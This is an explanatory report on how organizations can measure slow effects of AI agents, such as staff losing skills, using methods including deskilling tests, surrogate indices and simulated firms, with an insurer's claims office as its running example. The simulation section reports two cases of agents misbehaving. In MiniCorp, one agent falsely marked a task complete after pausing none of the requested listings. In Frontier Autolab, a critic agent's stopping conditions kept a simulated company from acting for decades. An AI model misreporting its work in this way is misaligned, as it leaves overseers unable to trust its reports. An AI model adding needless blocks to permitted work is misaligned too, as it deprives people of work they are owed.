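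Random selection of tasks matters as much here as in a trial. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) proposes measuring workers' skill on tasks that the company deliberately keeps from the AI or on those that fall to people because the AI has failed. The second kind requires no extra work to set up but can mislead. As the insurer's agent improves, the claims it cannot handle become harder, so handlers' scores on them may fall even if their skill stays the same. Claims that the insurer holds back at random do not have this problem.

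The test also has to include enough claims to detect a change in performance. If each of the twelve handlers decides 20 claims before the agent arrives and 20 different ones two years later, the office can measure the change in its overall score to within about 8 percentage points. With five claims each, the margin is about 15 points, too wide to detect the 10-point loss in the example. At half an hour per claim, the larger test takes 120 hours of work each time, but it also gives the handlers practice.

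Handlers need to trust that a bad result will not count against them. If the insurer ranks them by score, they may share answers or avoid the hardest claims. The insurer can instead report results for the whole office and show each handler their own score in private. Frequent testing also changes the results, because it keeps people in practice. If an insurer tests one office every month and never tests the others, it should expect the others to have lost more skill.

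### What such tests miss

The greater danger may be that handlers approve the agent's mistakes, and a test with the agent off can't detect this because handlers know they have to think for themselves. Sánchez reports that in studies of people reading medical images, accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. A handler could score 80% alone and still approve most of the agent's mistakes. To measure this, the insurer has to put a few deliberately wrong proposals in the handlers' queue and count how many they catch, with a safeguard that keeps these proposals from reaching policyholders.

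A fall in unaided scores does not by itself show that the agent has harmed the office. In the invented example, customers get correct decisions 88% of the time instead of 80%, and an insurer with a reliable backup might accept the loss of skill for that gain. The test measures the loss, but not how often the insurer will need the lost skill or what a failure would cost.

A test after three months cannot show the effects of using the agent for three years. Even if trainees stop acquiring the skill, the office's average score could stay level until the veterans retire. Reporting trainees' and veterans' scores separately would reveal the problem sooner, but only after some new hires have worked there long enough to be worth testing.

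## Estimating slow effects from early data and simulation

The agent that an insurer's new hires work with will have changed by the time the hires are worth testing. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and announced Fable 5.2 five months later. At that pace, a two-year study would span about five versions, and its final report would describe an agent no longer in use. The time horizons METR measures for AI agents have been doubling every few months, so the last version might also do far more of the office's work than the first.

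### Effects that outlast a model version

Only the study's results that depend on the model version, such as the agent's error rate, speed and running cost, would be out of date. The company can replace the model without changing how it divides work between the agent and its staff, so results about who settles disputed claims, whether trainees watch them do it, and who can reverse a refusal could still apply.

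Suppose a study finds that the agent decided 12% of claims wrongly, and that handlers who stopped settling disputed claims lost 10 points on an unaided test. A new version with an error rate of 3% makes the first result obsolete. The second probably still holds, because it depends on how people forget. But offices tend to give a better agent more of the work, so handlers will practice even less. Evaluators should therefore record how much work people still do under each version, so they can relate the loss of skill to lost practice rather than to the agent's version.

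*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, who listed treatments that change during an experiment among their unsolved problems. A long experiment measures the effect of the whole sequence of versions, but doesn't isolate the effect of the latest one. For an insurer deciding whether to have an agent at all, the sequence may be the right thing to measure, since any insurer with an agent will keep upgrading it. To learn what one upgrade does, the insurer can delay it for a few weeks in a random half of the offices that have the agent. That is long enough to reveal a change in errors or speed, but too short to reveal a slow change in skill.

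### How the surrogate index works

The insurer would still have to wait two years or more to measure the slow effects, unless it could predict them from early measurements, called surrogates, as doctors do when they use tumor size to predict survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into one prediction, using two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and records who received the treatment and their early measurements. The second is historical and contains the same early measurements and the later outcome, but nobody in it needs to have received the treatment.

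The historical data supply the index, and the experiment supplies the comparison:

surrogate index = expected later outcome, given the early measurements and starting characteristics

estimated effect = average index with the agent − average index without it

If the relationships are linear, the estimate comes from multiplying the agent's effect on each early measurement by that measurement's weight in the historical data, then adding the results.

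In an invented example, the insurer wants to know how an agent will change, after three years, the share of disputed claims that handlers can decide correctly by themselves. It has old records from 60 offices that never used an agent, and results from a six-month experiment in which randomly chosen offices received one.

| Early measurement | Weight in the old records | Agent's effect after six months | Contribution |
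|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed claims each handler settles per month | 1.5 points per claim | −6 claims | −9 points |
| Trainees' score on practice cases | 0.5 points per point | +4 points | +2 points |
| Predicted effect after three years | | | −7 points |

The prediction depends on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** The offices with and without the agent must be comparable, which random assignment takes care of on average.
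- **Surrogacy.** The agent's whole effect on the later outcome must pass through the early measurements. If the agent also bores experienced handlers so much that they quit in the second year, and neither measurement reflects this, the index will miss it.
- **Comparability.** The early measurements must predict the later outcome in the same way in both datasets. This fails if handlers learn more from each disputed claim when they have the agent's notes to read.

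Evaluators can't test these assumptions with the two datasets. A hidden common cause can also distort the weights. A good manager may both assign handlers more disputed claims and teach them well, in which case the weight on practice includes some of the benefit of teaching. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such causes leads to overestimates, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops another method for dealing with them. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which predictions from observational data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

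### A test against nine years of data

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a 1980s California job training program that randomly assigned welfare recipients to training or a comparison group. They tried to predict the program's effect in Riverside, where the experiment had 5,445 participants, using early results there and historical weights from 13,725 people at three other sites. They then compared the prediction with what happened over nine years.

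| Method | Estimated effect on employment (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Actual nine-year average | 6.4 |
| Surrogate index, first quarter only | 1.1 |
| Surrogate index, first six quarters | 6.1 |
| Assuming the average effect of the first six quarters would last | 11.7 |

With six quarters of data, the index was almost exactly right, while assuming that the early gain would last would have given an estimate nearly twice the true effect. But researchers needed the nine-year data to learn that six quarters were enough and one was not. The nine-year average also includes those first six quarters, which makes it easier to predict.

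The comparability assumption failed a direct test, so some of the accuracy may be luck. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters of data would fit any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. The insurer's problem is also harder, because it has to predict skill from counts of claims, whereas Athey and colleagues predicted employment largely from earlier employment.

### When the only surrogates are task metrics

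Suppose the insurer has only one early measurement, the number of claims closed per handler per day. In its old records, each additional daily claim went with a score 0.4 points higher three years later, because skilled handlers worked faster and closing claims gave them practice. The agent raises the count from about 17 to 42, so the index predicts

25 × 0.4 = +10 points

The fuller index predicted a loss of 7. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. The agent processes all the extra claims, so handlers don't learn from them, and the claim count doesn't reflect the practice they lose. The old records also include no office with close to 42 claims per handler. Collecting more records from similar offices would make the insurer more confident in the wrong answer without correcting it.

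Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks on informative ads predict purchases, but a clickbait ad can attract clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding a second surrogate, such as time spent on the seller's website, reduces the error.

Goodhart's law applies to surrogates too. Sigerson and colleagues describe a platform that finds a link between users' activity after 7 days and after 60, and then sends a notification every 7 days. The notifications raise 7-day activity without creating the habit that used to produce it. Similarly, if the insurer rewarded handlers for settling disputed claims by hand, the handlers might choose the easiest ones.

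### An agent that keeps running

The job training ended, but an agent usually stays. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, point out that the standard index estimates the later effect of a treatment that stops when the experiment does. The difference can be large. Suppose the agent costs an office 2 points of skill every half-year, and 80% of any earlier loss carries over:

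loss next half-year = 0.8 × loss now + 2

The loss shrinks to about 0.7 points by the end of the third year if the insurer removes the agent after the first half-year, but reaches 7.4 points if the agent keeps running.

Huang and colleagues instead use the experiment to learn how one period's measurements lead to the next period's while the treatment continues, then apply that step repeatedly to forecast later periods. They tested this on two experiments at the social network WeChat, each with more than a million users. The bias of their estimates was on average about 60% smaller than that of two simpler forecasting methods. But the method works only if each step resembles the last, and that could stop being true if a much better model took over another third of the claims.

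### How often early results mislead

Online platforms have the most experience with this problem, and most of it is reassuring. The experts at the workshop agreed that changes that help at first seldom turn out to be harmful. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that the ability to run more tests is probably worth the occasional mistake. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), the effect estimated with a surrogate index became indistinguishable from the effect on actual 18-month revenue after the first month. However, Sigerson and colleagues note that a comparison of the decisions based on each had little statistical power.

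Platforms also find it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the outcome itself. For the insurer, that would be a test of employees working without the agent after six months. The test measures skill directly and is easy to explain to managers, who tend to distrust an index whose changes nobody can explain.

But the exceptions resemble the harms that an agent might cause. Facebook removed some of the rules that kept low-quality material, such as clickbait, out of the feeds of a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. Deploying an agent is also a much bigger change than most of those the platforms tested, and the workshop's participants expected simple surrogates to do worse after radical changes.

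Participants also agreed that a company can't validate a surrogate without running some long experiments. One or two can show whether an index predicts well. To learn the index's weights from experiments alone, a company needs at least as many long experiments as surrogates, so an index with five indicators would take at least five. Few insurers could run that many on their own. Companies also tend to stop trials that go very badly, so long trials contain few examples of serious harm. Most participants thought that an index works only for the kind of change it was learned from, so one learned from customer service chatbots may mislead an insurer about an agent that decides claims.

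### Candidate early indicators

The table lists indicators an organization could measure within months, along with the evidence from earlier studies that they predict something later.

| Organizational effect | Early indicator | Later outcome | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional knowledge | Difficult cases that people settle without the agent | Unaided skill | Studies of ambulance crews and pizza stores found that the value of past experience fades, but the rate varies greatly between industries |
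| Institutional knowledge | Complexity of a codebase | Slower development | In the Cursor projects, rising complexity preceded fewer added lines, but only one month ahead |
| Process resilience | Work completed on the first day of a planned outage | Backlog and recovery time in a real outage | Direct but untested here; for pilots, practice with puzzling instruments did not predict better performance |
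| Accountability | Share of lost appeals that have the same cause | Mass reversals of decisions | Tribunal rulings against income averaging came years before Robodebt ended, but this is a single case |

To validate one of these indicators, researchers would have to show in several deployments that when an agent changes the indicator, the later outcome changes by about the predicted amount. The evidence in the last column is weaker than that, and much of it comes from workplaces without agents. An organization can use these indicators to decide where to look more closely, but should be wary of using them to forecast outcomes.

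Another candidate is to test what a newcomer can do with the organization's records. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with teams of AI agents that wrote their own working rules while developing software. New agents with no memory of that work then built a different product. Their software behaved correctly in 25.4% of test cases when they inherited no rules, 34.6% when they could read the old team's rules, and 41.2% when the system also enforced those rules. The insurer could have new handlers decide old claims, giving the office's records to only a random half of them. The difference between the two groups' scores would show how much the records help newcomers.

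### Fifty simulated years in nine decisions

Simulation might avoid the wait altogether. In *Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026), AI agents ran four imaginary companies through the simulated years 1990 to 2040, and all four runs took two days. Each company had sixteen roles, including a critic who attacked every proposal. In each of nine eras, departments wrote memos based on a briefing about the technology of the time, and the board decided what the company should become. A judge, played by the same AI model as the staff, then scored the decision. For the six eras that began between 1990 and 2020, it scored the decision against real history. The judge also added lessons to a handbook that the company had to use in later eras.

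In one company, the critic set numerical conditions for continuing, such as stopping unless at least three of ten support managers confirmed a recurring problem. The board accepted such conditions in every era. The company ran manual pilots for fifty years and never built a product, yet it had the highest average score in the historical eras, 66 out of 100 against 60 to 65 for the others. The scoring rules penalized bold claims more than missed opportunities, which made the company's inaction look prudent. Its handbook contained only lessons about how to test ideas, while the other companies' handbooks also covered markets or buyers. It changed its business at three of eight opportunities, while the others changed theirs every time.

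Ghosh acknowledges several weaknesses. The models' training data already covered which technologies had won. Scores tended to be higher in eras where the judge saw more signs of hindsight, so they may partly reflect recalled history rather than learning from experience. The later runs probably had access to records of the first, and a human wrote one board decision during a service failure. The four runs also differed in ways other than the critic, so comparing them can't show that the critic caused the paralysis. Ghosh proposes to repeat the experiment with an invented history, with events after the models' training data end, and without the critic.

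Each company made only nine major decisions over the fifty years and had no daily work in which skills could fade or records could go out of date.

### Simulations of daily work

*MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online retailer week by week. Agents with standing roles read sales data, message one another and propose decisions, and an agent acting as chief executive approves or rejects them. A separate program simulates customers, suppliers and competitors. The researchers can save the company's state and rerun the simulation from that point with a different decision, which provides the counterfactual that real organizations lack.

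Researchers ran two companies for 26 weeks from the same starting point. In one, they told three of the leaders to accept early advertising losses in order to learn about the market and build future sales.

| After 26 weeks | With long-term guidance | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | About $1,700 | About $50 |
| Revenue | About $31,000 | Under $200 |
| Gross profit after advertising | $1,913 | −$7 |

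The guided company kept advertising despite weak early returns, while the other gave up before it had sold much. The profit figures exclude refunds, unsold stock and overheads, and each kind of company was run only once. The simulated market also gives companies better search rankings later if they make early sales, so the guidance pointed the agents toward what that market rewards.

Whether such a result applies elsewhere depends on how realistic the simulated market is. Zeng and colleagues checked the market's responses against published research. After a simulated two-week stockout, for example, 59% of the lost sales were lost after the product was back in stock, which is consistent with evidence that shortages reduce later demand. Zeng and colleagues have not yet shown that their results hold across different simulated markets, and they warn that agents can learn behaviors that work only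 in the simulator.

In a separate set of 20 eight-week runs, the company faced problems such as a defective supplier or a shortage of parts. It took the expected action in 11 runs and part of it in another four. Zeng and colleagues scored actions because eight weeks was too short for the right repair to pay for itself. They also saw that a task metric can be wrong even when every worker is an AI agent. One agent asked another to pause 19 listings for out-of-stock products. The second sent detailed replies and marked the task complete, but paused none of the listings.

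That makes completion rates in other simulations harder to trust. *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (Zhu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) used a system called TaskWeave to simulate a year at a software company with 15 agents, and tested six AI models. Managers broke annual goals into quarterly, monthly and weekly plans. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the company met 82% of its monthly checkpoints on time and 93% eventually. With GLM-4-Flash, it met 58% of its weekly checkpoints on time and 68% eventually, and its monthly plans were too poorly structured to score. Another AI model wrote the checkpoints, and the researchers estimated completion from summaries of the work, which may not show when an agent only claimed to have done a task. All six models are now old, and Zhu and colleagues call their settings simplified abstractions of real organizations.

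### What simulated firms can tell about human staff

The agents in these simulations don't lose skills they haven't used for two years, and they don't retire or quit out of boredom. A simulated claims office staffed with them would show no deskilling even if the real office had a lot. Its designer could program the handlers to forget 5% of what they know each month, but that rate would have to come from data on real people, because the simulation could only work out its consequences.

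Simulations are more informative about problems that depend on how a company organizes its work. In MiniCorp, the quality engineer could detect a defective batch but only the supply lead could put it on hold, so stopping a defective batch required a message between them. A human office can have the same weakness, and a simulation can help find it before customers notice. The finding would still need checking, since employees may talk in person when nobody answers an email.

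The insurer could also test its methods on a simulated office. It would program the simulated handlers to lose skill at a known rate, replace the agent's model every five months, and give its analysts only the first six months of data. If their surrogate index doesn't detect the programmed loss of skill, they should not use it to decide how many trainees to hire.

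## Who carries out long-term evaluations and what the law requires

An insurer may know how to measure slow effects but never do it if nobody is responsible for scheduling the tests, paying for them and acting on the results. Researchers have proposed routines for this work, and European and American rules now require parts of it.

### The six stages of CIRCLE

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a paper in the proceedings of a 2026 conference, sets out a routine for organizations that use AI. It distinguishes three kinds of effect. Primary effects, which most task metrics record, are the system's immediate outputs, such as right or wrong answers. Secondary effects are changes in how people work, including their workflows, job roles and decisions. Tertiary effects build up from these over longer periods and include changes in a company's productivity or profits.

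The routine has six stages, and each produces a document that evaluators use in the next. Schwartz and colleagues illustrate it with schools that plan to give teachers and students a chatbot.

| Stage | What evaluators do | Document | In the classroom example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Ask the people affected what matters to them | Context brief | Teachers and students might leave their own judgments to the chatbot |
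| Identify | Turn the concern into something observable and choose methods | Evaluation design plan | Look for changes in how teachers review content and make decisions |
| Represent | Run trials with a varied group of people | Evaluation execution plan | Enroll teachers who differ in school, seniority and experience with AI |
| Compare | Connect the observations to the original concern | Findings synthesis report | Count how often teachers check AI-written quizzes against the required learning outcomes |
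| Learn | Explain the results to the people who must act on them | Stakeholder insights brief | Teachers discuss the results and adjust how they use the chatbot |
| Extend | Keep monitoring, and return to the first stage when conditions change | Continuous monitoring plan | Follow reliance and learning among students and across classrooms, schools and the district |

Schwartz and colleagues report no trial of the CIRCLE framework. Their classroom example is only an illustration, so there is no evidence yet that organizations following the six stages make better decisions. They also acknowledge that the process is slower and more expensive than automated testing.

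CIRCLE has two weaknesses when effects are slow. First, monitoring comes last, so unless someone planned for it in the second stage, an organization could reach monitoring without having measured its staff's skills before the deployment. Second, people can raise only the concerns they have thought of. In the claims office, handlers might mention their workload and the manager speed, while nobody asks whether today's trainees will be able to settle a flood claim in 2029.

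Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, describe the first stage in more detail. All three also worked on CIRCLE, so their paper is not independent support for it. In their invented example, a publicly owned rail company uses AI to rank applicants for controller jobs, and recruiters can ask a chatbot about each candidate. Evaluators collect the staff's worries, then name and define each one. The worry that employees are losing critical skills becomes "over-reliance", and the worry that the tool shifts liability to frontline workers becomes "accountability".

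The evaluators then describe how each harm could arise. For instance, recruiters short of time might accept the top-ranked applicants by default. The evaluators therefore need to find out how often recruiters override a ranking, whether anyone records the overrides, and whether recruiters read the chatbot's summary before the application. They could not learn any of this by testing the ranking software alone. However, none of the example's four priorities concerns process resilience, such as whether the company could still hire controllers if the tool stopped working.

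Holmes and colleagues call for trials in real deployments. They warn that organizations can lack the expertise to do this work themselves, and that internal documents are often incomplete or out of date.

### A sector example from medicine

*Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) proposes a framework for ambient AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and draft the clinician's notes. Ekstrom examined six published evaluations of scribes in real clinics. Ekstrom writes that all six soundly measured time saved or clinicians' satisfaction, but the article's table lists only five as doing so. None tracked clinicians' reasoning over time, systematically compared AI-written notes with human ones for lost content, or reported results by patients' language. Follow-up ranged from one month to about a year. Ekstrom selected the six without a second reviewer and not as a representative sample,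 so they can't show how common these gaps are.

One of these evaluations shows how a total can make a gain look larger than it is. The health system Kaiser Permanente reportedly saved nearly 16,000 hours of documentation in 10 weeks, or about 14 minutes per week for each of more than 7,000 physicians. The time saved also does not measure whether trainees still learn to reason through a case if they no longer write the notes.

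Ekstrom proposes testing trainees on standard cases when they enter a program, midway through and when they leave, both with and without AI. Researchers would compare them with trainees in similar programs that adopt AI scribes later. A cheaper version for a single program tests trainees only with AI, so it omits the tests most likely to reveal deskilling.

Ekstrom's suggestions for everyday monitoring are easier to copy. For one note in 20, a clinician can write a short version before reading the AI's draft, then compare the two. Small practices can send anonymized notes to a professional society, whose reviewers look for patterns that no single practice could detect. Ekstrom presents the possible harms of AI scribes as hypotheses and supports continued use of the scribes wherever clinics can show local benefits.

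### The EU's Platform Work Directive

Article 10 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive applies to platforms such as Uber that organize people's work through an app. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how individual decisions that its automated systems make or support affect the people who work through it, including their working conditions and equal treatment.

Workers' representatives must take part in the evaluation and receive information on it, and workers and the authorities can also request this information. The platform must employ enough evaluators, give them the authority to override automated decisions, and not punish them for using it. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a decision that violated someone's rights, the platform must prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off. When a platform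 with more than 250 workers in a country plans to introduce or substantially change such a system, Article 13 also requires it to pay the reasonable costs of an expert who advises the workers' representatives.

Companies' duties under a directive generally depend on national law, which EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to pass. Only four countries met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, identifies them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. The European Commission must review the directive by December 2, 2029, when many platforms may have completed at most one evaluation.

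### The EU's AI Act

Article 26 of the AI Act requires an organization that uses a high-risk AI system to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organization must keep the system's logs for at least six months, and must suspend the system if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Article 72 requires suppliers to collect and analyze data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still complies with the act.

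Both articles were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the section containing Article 26. That section will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as hiring and public benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) confirms that these dates apply to both suppliers and users.

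*EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the provisions the Omnibus did not postpone, including Article 72, began to apply on August 2, 2026. But Article 72 requires suppliers to monitor compliance with requirements that the Omnibus did postpone, so it probably has little practical effect until those requirements apply. The Omnibus also replaced a planned binding template for monitoring plans with guidance, due by September 2, 2027. This gives suppliers more flexibility, but may make their plans harder to compare.

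The claims agent would probably fall outside these rules. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not home insurance claims. The agent could become high-risk if it also rated handlers' performance or assigned them work based on their behavior. Annex III also covers systems that reclaim public benefits, as Michigan's did.

Two details limit how much monitoring under the act can reveal about slow effects. Users monitor a system according to the supplier's instructions, so the supplier has considerable influence over what they look for. The six-month retention period for logs is also too short for a two-year evaluation. Logs can matter for even longer than two years, as Michigan's did in court.

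### Rules for US federal agencies

American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Its strictest rules cover high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put these rules into practice. They must test such a system before using it and write an impact assessment that covers its expected benefits, costs and reassessment schedule. They must then monitor it for harm, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal.

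An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, although its chief AI officer can grant waivers, and limited pilots can be exempt. The memorandum does not bind private companies or state agencies, so it would not have applied to Michigan's system.

| Rule | Institutional knowledge | Process resilience | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Not covered | Not covered | Evaluators can override decisions, and only a human can close a worker's account |
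| AI Act, Article 26 | Overseers must be competent, but nobody has to test whether other staff keep their skills | Users must suspend a dangerous system, but need not test whether they can work without it | Human overseers, logs, and notice to workers |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Not covered | The system's performance, not the organization's | Suppliers document whether their systems comply |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Training for the system's operators | A fail-safe where practicable | Human oversight and appeals |

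None of these rules requires an organization to estimate what would have happened without the system, or to test its staff with the system switched off. An organization could comply with all of these rules and still not replace its experts when they retire.

### Who pays and who publishes

An insurer that pays for a two-year evaluation and publishes it gives its competitors the results for free. It also risks a bad result reaching customers, courts or politicians. Amazon's internal injury studies ended up in a critical Senate report, a risk that companies avoid by never studying the question. Companies are therefore more likely to publish favorable results than unfavorable ones. As Ekstrom notes, an organization that has published no measurements may still have made some.

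Suppliers prefer task metrics partly because they are easy to record and help buyers compare products. Suppliers cannot test the customer's employees for loss of skill, which may take longer to develop than the contract lasts. They also have little commercial reason to look for it, since a customer whose staff can no longer do the work without the agent is less likely to cancel.

Every possible evaluator has some disadvantage. The claims manager knows the office best but may get a bonus that depends on the number of closed claims. The supplier has detailed logs but wants the company to renew its contract. An internal auditor is more independent but may know little about experiments. Outside researchers have less reason to favor the agent, but the company usually decides what they can see and publish. The software company that doubled its pull requests let researchers analyze its records,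 whereas Amazon gave a Senate committee few documents. None of the four rules above gives outside researchers a right to a company's data.

Ekstrom suggests that organizations publish their evaluation plans before deployment and commit to reporting negative results, and that suppliers disclose how performance changes after they update a model. Publishing the plan first is especially useful because it lets outsiders see when results are missing. Several insurers could send their results to a trade association that publishes only the combined figures, which would reduce the cost and embarrassment for each.

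### Cost, delay and gaming

Long evaluations are expensive, particularly for small organizations. Suppose the insurer tests twelve handlers in each of two offices on 20 old claims each, three times in two years. At half an hour per claim, this takes 720 hours. Checking refused claims and records adds about 160 hours, and an auditor who spends a quarter of the working week on the project adds about 900. At $60 an hour, the total is about $107,000. Keeping one office without the agent costs far more. If the agent saves $200,000 per office a year, the insurer gives up $400,000 over two years.

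For an insurer with 20 offices, the evaluation would cost about 6% of the $8 million that the agent could save. An insurer with one office has no second office to keep without the agent for comparison, but the other parts of the evaluation could still cost a fifth of what the agent saves. It would do better to count the claims that people still settle themselves, run a few cheap tests, and work with other insurers on the rest.

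Evaluation can also delay a useful agent. Waiting two months for baseline measurements would cost each office about $33,000 in lost savings and delay any improvement in service for policyholders. The insurer can avoid most of this delay by taking the measurements while the supplier connects the agent to the insurer's systems. It should not demand proof of long-term safety before starting, because nobody can have that proof until some office has used the agent for years. It can start with claims that are easy to reopen and use the results to decide how much more work to give the agent.

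The new measures can become targets too. For example, the office might leave people only the easiest disputed claims. Drawing the claims at random prevents this, and using new cases in every test keeps handlers from memorizing answers. The auditor should test everyone on the staff list so that the office can't leave out weak handlers. Some preparation is harmless, since practicing a wide range of disputed claims builds the skill the insurer wants. But any measure can be gamed, so the insurer should avoid tying anyone's pay to these results.

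### A 24-month plan for the claims office

In this plan, the office of twelve handlers takes baseline measurements in months 1 and 2 and starts using the agent in month 3. A similar office works without the agent for all 24 months. An internal auditor who reports to the board, not to the claims manager, runs the evaluation. Before the agent starts, the insurer names one person who can halt it and another who can reverse its refusals. The supplier agrees to keep all logs for the full period and to announce every model change.

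| What the insurer measures | When | By whom | Result that would change the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly drawn disputed claims that people settle without the agent | Every month from month 3 | Claims manager, with checks by the auditor | Fewer than 50 a month: the agent hands more claims back |
| Each handler's unaided decisions on 20 old disputed claims | Months 2, 12 and 24 | Auditor, in both offices | The score falls 10 points more than in the other office: handlers get half a day of practice a week |
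| 100 refused claims, which a handler decides again without seeing the first decision | Months 2, 6, 12, 18 and 24 | Experienced handler from another office | The share of wrong refusals rises by 10 points: the agent can only propose refusals, and a person checks each one in full |
| Deliberately wrong proposals that handlers fail to catch | Months 6, 12, 18 and 24 | Auditor | Handlers miss more than a third: each handler gets fewer proposals an hour |
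| Work completed without the agent, for a morning and later for a day | Months 9, 15 and 24 | Head of operations, with the auditor present | The office completes less than half of its old daily number: the agent gets no new types of claim until the office does better |
| Share of 50 past decisions that a handler can explain from the record | Months 2, 12 and 24 | Auditor | The share falls by 20 points: the supplier and the office improve what they record |
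| Trainees who qualify and experts who leave | Months 12 and 24 | Human resources department | More leave than qualify in both years: the insurer hires trainees and reserves claims for them |
| Days taken to correct each known error, including open cases | Every month | Head of complaints | Any case stays open for more than 30 days: its owner must explain the delay to the board |

Handlers see their own scores, while the manager sees only the office's. The handlers' representative receives the same results as the board.

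Some of these thresholds are no larger than the margin of error. The difference between the two offices' changes in unaided scores has a margin of error of at least 11 points, so a fall of 10 points could be due to chance. The insurer can reasonably introduce half a day of practice a week on weak evidence, because it is inexpensive and easy to stop. Removing the agent could be a serious mistake, so the insurer should first repeat the test with more claims.

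Good results should change the deployment too. If by month 24 the handlers' unaided scores have held steady or improved, wrong refusals have become rarer, and the office can manage a day without the agent, the insurer would have good reason to introduce the agent in the comparison office and try it on some of the disputed claims. If the supplier replaces the model during the plan, the auditor should check a new sample of refusals within a month but can leave the skill tests on their original schedule.
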